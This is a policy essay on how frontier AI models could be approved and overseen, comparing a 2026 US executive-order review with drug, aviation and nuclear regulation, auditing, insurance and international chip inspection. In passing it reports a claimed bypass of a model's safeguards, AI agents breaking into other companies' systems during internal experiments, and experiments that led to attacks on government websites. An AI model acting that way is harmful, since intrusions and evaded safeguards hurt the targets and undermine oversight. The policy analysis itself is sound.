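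Some details address the Nimrod problem directly. According to 卜, a staff member outside the team that wrote the case has to look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk separately, and write up both in a dissent. The training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company is supposed to be ready to pause all training that depends on it.

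OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the reviews over a model's whole life. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞. This provides much of the procedure that advocates of approval want, but it doesn't set the limit. Each reviewer still has to decide how much risk is too much, and two reviewers could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same case.

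### When nobody can produce the number

If a developer has done all of this and still can't say whether the risk is below the limit, Russell would say it has not met the requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject, which suggests that a limit on extinction risk shouldn't apply at all.

Both positions go too far if taken literally. If limits covered only measurable risks, a developer could escape them by understanding its product less, and the least understood systems would face the lightest rules. But if an unmeasured risk always counted as a failure, a regulator could refuse to approve any product. For example, no test could show that a new spreadsheet program has less than a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing human extinction, but nobody asks for such a test because nobody can describe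 how the program would cause it.

The demand for proof is therefore justified only if there is already some reason to take the danger seriously. That reason is stronger now than when Russell testified in 2023. Astra's abilities and the July attack on Hugging Face are good evidence that frontier models can do serious damage without step-by-step instructions. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, and Russell and his critics would still disagree about that risk.

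Aviation regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, had been in service for five years when the 1993 papers showed that nobody could measure such software to one failure in a billion hours. Regulators kept that limit for the aircraft's systems but accepted a development assurance process for the software in place of a measured failure rate. Regulators can therefore allow a technology whose risk they can't measure without exempting its manufacturers from safety requirements. Frontier developers can't yet offer an equivalent process, because nobody knows which training methods reliably produce a safe model.

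Until AI risk can be measured reliably, capability thresholds could determine who has the burden of proof. A regulator would need evidence of danger to block a model below the threshold, while the developer of a model above it would need to make a convincing safety case. Reviewers would use a stated risk limit to judge how convincing that case had to be. The government would have to set the threshold, since a company that set its own would be deciding when it had to make a safety case.

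## Who would judge safety, and by what standard?

Someone has to read a developer's safety case and decide whether it is good enough. In 2026 the US government moved towards doing this for frontier models, and one of its officials compared the plan to drug approval.

### From "FDA drug" to voluntary review

Kevin Hassett said on Fox Business on 6 May that models that might create security weaknesses should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. A month earlier, Anthropic had shown that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old.

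The White House invited AI executives to the signing of the order on 21 May, but President Trump called it off that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. James Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, wanted stronger public oversight than the order offered. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), he notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. He also points out that the draft would have blocked nothing, because companies could choose whether to take part and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Its toughest provision would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch.

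Trump signed an order on 2 June without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft's 90 days had become 30.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't specify what happens if the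 government dislikes what it finds. It also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that Bengio and Russell stress.

### Two models withdrawn and returned

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before letting any foreigner use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted because another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

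The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and said the government had not supported its position in detail in writing.

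Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. It would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The wider launch followed on 9 July, after officials agreed to it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review was by then voluntary in name only. The two cases show that a company takes a risk if it refuses a request, but they are weaker evidence of a working licensing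 system, because officials seem to have settled each case by negotiation.

In early August the administration finished the detailed framework for the reviews and showed it to selected companies. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration would not publish it. An official declined to tell Reuters which measures the tests would use or how the government would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus went through them in September and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework "very partly". It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't even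 know which models it covered.

Two further steps added promises but no rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". In October he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its 120 days run until mid-February 2027. In December 2026, an American developer with a new frontier model therefore still faces a voluntary review under a secret framework, and knows that the government has already used export controls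 once.

### The review and the FDA, point by point

| | FDA approval of a drug | US review of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | An executive order that disclaims any power to license |
| Standard | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety, explained in public guidance | Classified tests of hacking ability and an unpublished framework |
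| Who judges | Civilian doctors, statisticians and chemists, sometimes after a public meeting of outside advisers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials |
| Reasons | A letter to the company listing what is wrong, and published reviews of approved drugs | None required |
| Appeal | Within the agency, then in federal court | None in the order |

Just Security argues that the president could not have ordered mandatory permits without a statute authorizing them, and that the courts would have stopped him. The Commerce Department did have a statute for its letter to Anthropic, but it was an export-control law that exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. Anthropic got its models back through private talks.

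Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who wants far less regulation than Görgen does, objects to the same gap. On the day Trump signed the order, Londoño warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). In a July article for Cato, he wrote that nobody knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He argued that the FDA at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks on technical grounds. Görgen objects that the FDA is accountable to the public under a public statute, while almost nobody outside the government can hold classified evaluations to account. Both critics describe a system in which nobody could show that the regulator had made a mistake. Londoño and the Center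 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both want Congress to write a process into law.

It is reasonable to keep the test questions classified, because a company could train its model to do well on published ones, and a detailed test of hacking ability might teach hackers something. But the government could still publish what kinds of ability make a model "covered" and what safeguards would then be enough. Medical examiners keep next year's exam secret and still tell candidates what it covers, what the pass mark is and how to appeal.

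The choice of the NSA is also easier to defend than Görgen allows. The order is about hacking, and the agency employs some of the best hackers in the country. But it has a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy as well as helping to fix them, so a model that is good at finding them is useful to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide who meets it leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. The civilian alternative, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has lost influence. Officials told it to pause public reports on the models it tests while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

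The FDA does not always work as the left-hand column describes. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. A congressional investigation later found that agency staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had written a briefing for the advisers with the company. But the advisers met in public and the FDA published its statistician's objections, so doctors and insurers could see how weak the case was. Many declined to use or pay for the drug, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. Under the American review of AI models, outsiders would have no comparable record to examine.

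### What the FAA left to Boeing

A regulator can depend too heavily on the companies it regulates, even with a statute, a published standard and a right of appeal. The best-documented case is the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking. The agency used to appoint many of these people individually, but a 2005 rule let companies choose and manage them. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by late 2016.

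The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On flights off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

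During certification, Boeing had more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA staff responsible for the aircraft didn't know. Boeing had also rated a false activation in normal flight as only "major", two ranks below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in 2020 that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and it found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

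Boeing had a strong motive to hide MCAS, because it would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX had required pilots to train in a simulator. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a closer review. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

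In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The MAX returned to service with software that compares readings from both sensors. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, and investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight.

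Delegation alone can't be the explanation, because the FAA also relied on it during the decades when flying became extraordinarily safe. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to notice what it hasn't been told. This is a serious worry for AI, because developers know far more about their models than anyone outside. OpenAI's new procedure, in which an employee from outside the team writes a dissent to each safety case, puts that employee in a similar position to Boeing's authorised staff. A regulator could copy the 2020 reforms by approving the person who writes the dissent, receiving it directly, and penalising managers who pressure the writer. The expanded MCAS also shows why developers should have to report even seemingly small changes to a model that a regulator has already examined.

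AI companies already have a good deal of influence over the American review. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the August meeting on the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Axios says that Sacks insisted on a voluntary system to prevent "regulatory capture", in which the biggest labs end up controlling their regulator. A secret framework that the biggest labs have read and most of their rivals haven't seems unlikely to prevent that.

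### Who has the expertise

A government that wants to rely less on companies needs its own experts. The established regulators have thousands:

| Body | Approximate staff | Can it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Nearly 20,000 before cuts in 2025 | Yes |
| FAA | 45,000, of whom more than 7,000 work on safety oversight | Yes |
| NRC | Just under 3,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | No |
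| CAISI | 30 | No |

The gap is smaller than the totals imply. Most FAA employees direct air traffic, and the FDA also inspects food. There are also only a few frontier developers, whereas the FDA approves about 50 entirely new drugs a year on top of its other work. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, which is a lot for 30 people. But those evaluations are unlikely to have all been as thorough as a drug review, in which a team of FDA doctors, pharmacologists, chemists and statisticians spends most of a year on one drug.

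The NRC permanently stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they have offices, can walk into the control room, and see how operators behave on an ordinary day. CAISI and the British institute mostly test models that companies choose to show them. Neither would normally have seen the internal experiments in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Resident inspectors at the few largest AI companies would probably tell a regulator more than another round of tests before each release.

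Funding is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls CAISI "chronically underfunded", Federal News Network reports. CAISI had received $30 million since 2024, less than its counterparts in Canada or Singapore. The institute suggests $50 million to $100 million a year. Drug companies and reactor operators pay fees for their own reviews. If five frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, they would cover the full $100 million with a tiny fraction of what they spend on training and running their models. But the fees would make the agency dependent on the companies it reviews, as the AI Now Institute worries has happened at the FDA, unless Congress fixed the fees in law and gave the companies no say in how the agency spent them. Hiring would be harder, since AI companies can offer an experienced researcher many times a civil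 servant's salary.

### A new agency, auditors or insurers

The remedies for a weak regulator are roughly to build a stronger one or to have someone else do the checking. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, examines four popular tools: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It finds technical and institutional problems with each and warns against assuming that any of them will work. A licensing agency needs criteria that nobody has agreed on and specialists that governments struggle to hire, and its requirements may protect established companies from competition. Auditing avoids some of these problems but needs standards to audit against, access to the company's systems, and auditors who don't depend on the company's goodwill.

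Altman and Marcus both proposed a new agency in 2023. It could at least start with a clear mandate and a civilian staff, but a president can't create licensing powers by order, which is also why Hassett's comparison failed. Congress would have to pass a law, and the agency would have to write rules and defend them in court. Under ordinary American procedure, a major rule often takes years. Congress could shorten the procedure for AI, but that would leave less room for the public comment and judicial review that Görgen and Londoño find missing from the present system.

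The most detailed plan for the alternative is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues. Outside auditors would use a developer's confidential information to check its claims about safety and security and to assess its practices. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously and assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

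Even without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, and whether the safeguards described in its safety case exist. At Boeing, an outside auditor with full access might have found the 2012 simulator test.

Whether an auditor reports a problem depends partly on who is paying. Arthur Andersen approved Enron accounts that hid enormous debts. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly chose some of these factories and assigned auditors to them at random. A central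 fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories began to pollute less.

The same arrangement could work for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the auditors, and a second team would rerun a sample of the tests. This is easier than remeasuring past smoke emissions because the model can be stored. The September accord includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a voluntary pledge can't by itself stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure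 buildings and experience with AI, and don't need the developers' money. The proposal would leave the final decision with the government and add some time to each review.

Bengio has suggested making AI developers carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. An insurer has an interest in pricing the risk correctly, unlike the developer or an auditor paid a fixed fee.

The nuclear system is more complicated than ordinary insurance. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American operators to show that they could pay for an accident, and has limited what they would have to pay. Each large plant now buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is

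$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.166 billion), or about $16 billion.

Above the pool's limit, Congress would decide who paid. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, so the pool would cover only about a tenth of the cost of the worst accident a reactor owner has to worry about. A pool that size would cover an even smaller share of a major AI catastrophe. Price-Anderson also gives the industry something close to a subsidy, since operators don't pay to insure against losses above the limit.

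The shared pool may still be the part most worth copying, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect one another's plants. Its ratings affect what the companies pay for insurance. AI developers may soon be able to try something similar. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let them form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. However, the nuclear institute works alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant that ignores the institute's advice, while an AI version would have no such regulator.

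Insurers may not want the business. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, partly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the developer would have to stop, so insurers would in effect have a veto. Some advocates would welcome that. Others would want the state to act as the insurer of last resort, as it partly does for reactors, but officials would then have to estimate the risk themselves to set the premium. Either way, the law would have to require insurance before training or internal testing began.

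## Can approval rules hold across borders?

The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market while other countries were selling it. National approval works for medicines because a drug's harms mostly occur in the country where people take it, but an AI model can harm people in countries where nobody has approved or sold it. In the summer of 2026, AI companies' experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia. An Australian rule on which models companies may sell there would not have stopped those attacks.

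A country that refuses to approve a model can't easily stop its citizens from downloading it if a developer elsewhere publishes the weights. At the 2023 hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio warned that anyone could retune a published model for a harmful task very cheaply, without spending the hundred million dollars it had cost to train. He said he didn't know how to fix this, but that governments could at least stop companies from releasing more such models. But each government can stop only the companies it controls. Russell thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible.

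A national approval rule could also favour countries without one. This is less of a problem for sales in the home market, because a Swiss drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell in America just as an American one does. But requiring approval before training or internal use would slow a developer down while foreign rivals used their own newest models to build the next ones. Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for calling off the signing in May, even though that order was voluntary.

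### What the two agencies do

People who want international rules for AI usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Russell told the senators that an international coordinating body seemed essential, and that its supporters disagreed about which of these to copy. He also listed the International Maritime Organization, whose role in shipping is similar to ICAO's in aviation.

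The IAEA, founded in 1957, is best known for its inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the agency check. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency's board can report a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.

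These inspections, known as safeguards, are meant to prevent the spread of weapons, but a plant could account for all its uranium and still be at risk of a meltdown. The IAEA's role in reactor safety is mainly advisory. It publishes standards and sends teams of experts to countries that invite them, but governments can ignore the teams' recommendations. In 2007 one team advised Japan to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies, and Japan replaced them only after Fukushima. National regulators license reactors, and the numerical limits that Russell and Tegmark want to borrow are part of that national system.

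Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" sometimes merge the agency's safeguards role with safety regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that the agency monitors the safety and security of nuclear plants to ensure that companies and states comply with agreed safeguards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, is more careful, comparing IAEA safeguards to inspections of large data centres. The IAEA has no power to decide whether a reactor is safe, though someone who hears "IAEA for AI" may imagine an international body that makes that decision for each model.

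ICAO, which governments created by treaty in 1944, sets minimum standards for national regulators to apply, audits the regulators and publishes the results. It doesn't certify aircraft. Its standards matter because other countries act on them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have similar policies. In 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating two years later.

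| | What it checks | What can happen to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Whether nuclear material is missing or undeclared | The board reports it to the Security Council |
| IAEA safety reviews | How well reactors or regulators follow the agency's standards, at the country's invitation | The team makes recommendations |
| ICAO audits | Whether national regulators apply the minimum standards | Other countries restrict its airlines |

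The aviation system can spread a regulator's mistakes, because countries generally rely on one another's certificates. Regulators around the world let the Boeing 737 MAX fly largely because the FAA had approved it. But they could still ground it themselves, and China did so the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA.

### Bengio's, Trager's and Belfield's designs

In his 2023 written testimony, Bengio called for a treaty and a UN agency "akin to the IAEA". The Press Herald reported that he had outlined a regime similar to the international rules on nuclear technology. But most of what he described is closer to ICAO. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and countries would use trade barriers to pressure those that didn't comply. His testimony linked to the proposal by Trager and colleagues, which works out this approach in detail.

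Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. In one version, a country would qualify by licensing large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

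A country might also have to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. This requirement is probably the best idea in the proposal. Under most treaties, governments have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to the others. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a government that spared an ally would risk losing its own certificate. But if one very large market left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such departures could weaken the agreement or end it.

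The design also keeps foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets, since each country's regulator would oversee its own companies. But it covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape the rules by putting its most dangerous project under military control.

The import ban would be much harder to enforce than a flight ban. An airport can turn an aircraft away, but a model can arrive over the internet, and customs officers can't tell from a machine part whether an uncertified model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban would probably work against companies that openly sell AI services, but it would do little to stop free downloads.

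Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, relies more on inspection. He would begin with national rules requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs, later to submit risk assessments as well, and eventually to get permission. An international agency would harmonise these rules and check compliance, at first remotely and later by visiting data centres. Under a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency hadn't found compliant. He also suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models in a joint project.

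Permission before training would cover the theft and escape risks that approval before release misses. But an exact copy of the nuclear system would exempt the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, from mandatory inspection. Both are among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects those powers' facilities only where they volunteer them. Belfield's own version would probably leave out China, since he considers an agency of the United States and its allies more likely.

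### What an inspector could count

The most common objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. A model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that a person can carry in a pocket. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.

Belfield replies that inspectors should look at the training, which needs a great deal of visible equipment. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips on the market are of this advanced kind. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each item under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A registry of who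 owns the chips could start with reports from just six companies.

Inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip. Suppose that a registry lists a million and someone has secretly moved 1% of them. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are where they should be is

0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

They would therefore have a 95% chance of discovering the problem. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a chip were 8,000 km further away than it should be, the message and reply would together take at least 80 milliseconds longer. To look for secret training runs, auditors could send a small task to randomly chosen chips and see which were too busy to reply in time.

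This convincingly answers the claim that there is nothing to inspect. But counting chips would show only that a large training run was possible or under way. It wouldn't show whether the resulting model was safe, just as IAEA safeguards don't show whether a reactor is safe. An international system would also need something like ICAO's standards and audits, so that every country judged its developers' safety cases in a similar way. After describing the aviation and shipping bodies, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

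Chip inspections would also become less useful over time. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year. A developer would need about 1,200 chips after four years and about 400 after five, too few to require Trager and colleagues' data centre licence. Faster chips would shorten this period. Regulators could lower the threshold, but many governments would have to agree on each change to an international one, and the number of data centres to inspect would keep growing. Belfield says his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

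Chip smuggling is already a problem. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Belfield judged in 2024 that little was getting through. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own AI chips. They are less efficient than the best American designs and fewer in number, but they couldn't be counted under a treaty among America's allies.

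Inspections could probably delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities by some years, as long as China took part. They would not affect weights that developers have already published. The delay would be most valuable if governments used it to build defences or to learn how to make models with these abilities safe.

Another objection is that AI developers are private companies with trade secrets, whereas governments ran most early nuclear programmes. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. Private ownership makes inspections harder to negotiate, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely inspects commercial chemical plants.

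Time is a more serious obstacle. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and countries agreed the model for its present inspections in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Even then, inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The system has still done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today, though alliances and American pressure also helped. But if Hinton is right that only a year or two may remain before the situation becomes much worse, an AI agency that developed at the same pace would come far too late.

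The nuclear powers also shared a fear of more countries getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues think the leading powers' interests diverge more on AI, partly because each might use an inspectorate to learn about the other's best companies. But they see some common ground in preventing global catastrophes and keeping dangerous models away from small groups.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese diplomacy started from that common ground. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

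Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

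None of these announcements includes approval before release or inspection of data centres. The incident channel is the most practical part, and it resembles aviation's reporting systems more than the IAEA. China is setting up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, Xi offered to work through it with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries. If its members adopted different standards from those of America's allies, a single system of certificates would be harder to build.

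On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes countries will reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

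The compact, as announced, requires no approval before training or release and creates no international inspectorate. The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but the announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, whether they could enter a data centre, or what would happen if they found a problem. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may clarify some of this.

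Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and Belfield both assume the opposite order, with the leading countries regulating their own developers first and then harmonising their rules. ICAO's audits, for example, depend on national regulators already existing. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. The United States looks unlikely to agree to compulsory approval for now, since Trump's June order disclaims any power to license models.

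A disaster could change this quickly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments prepare, and recommends drafting treaties in advance, including red lines for unacceptable risks. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Their treaty on reactor safety took eight years and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties for unsafe reactors. An agreement to report AI incidents might be similarly quick. Inspecting data centres would take longer because inspectors would first need a list of who owns the chips. Governments could start compiling that list before any treaty exists.
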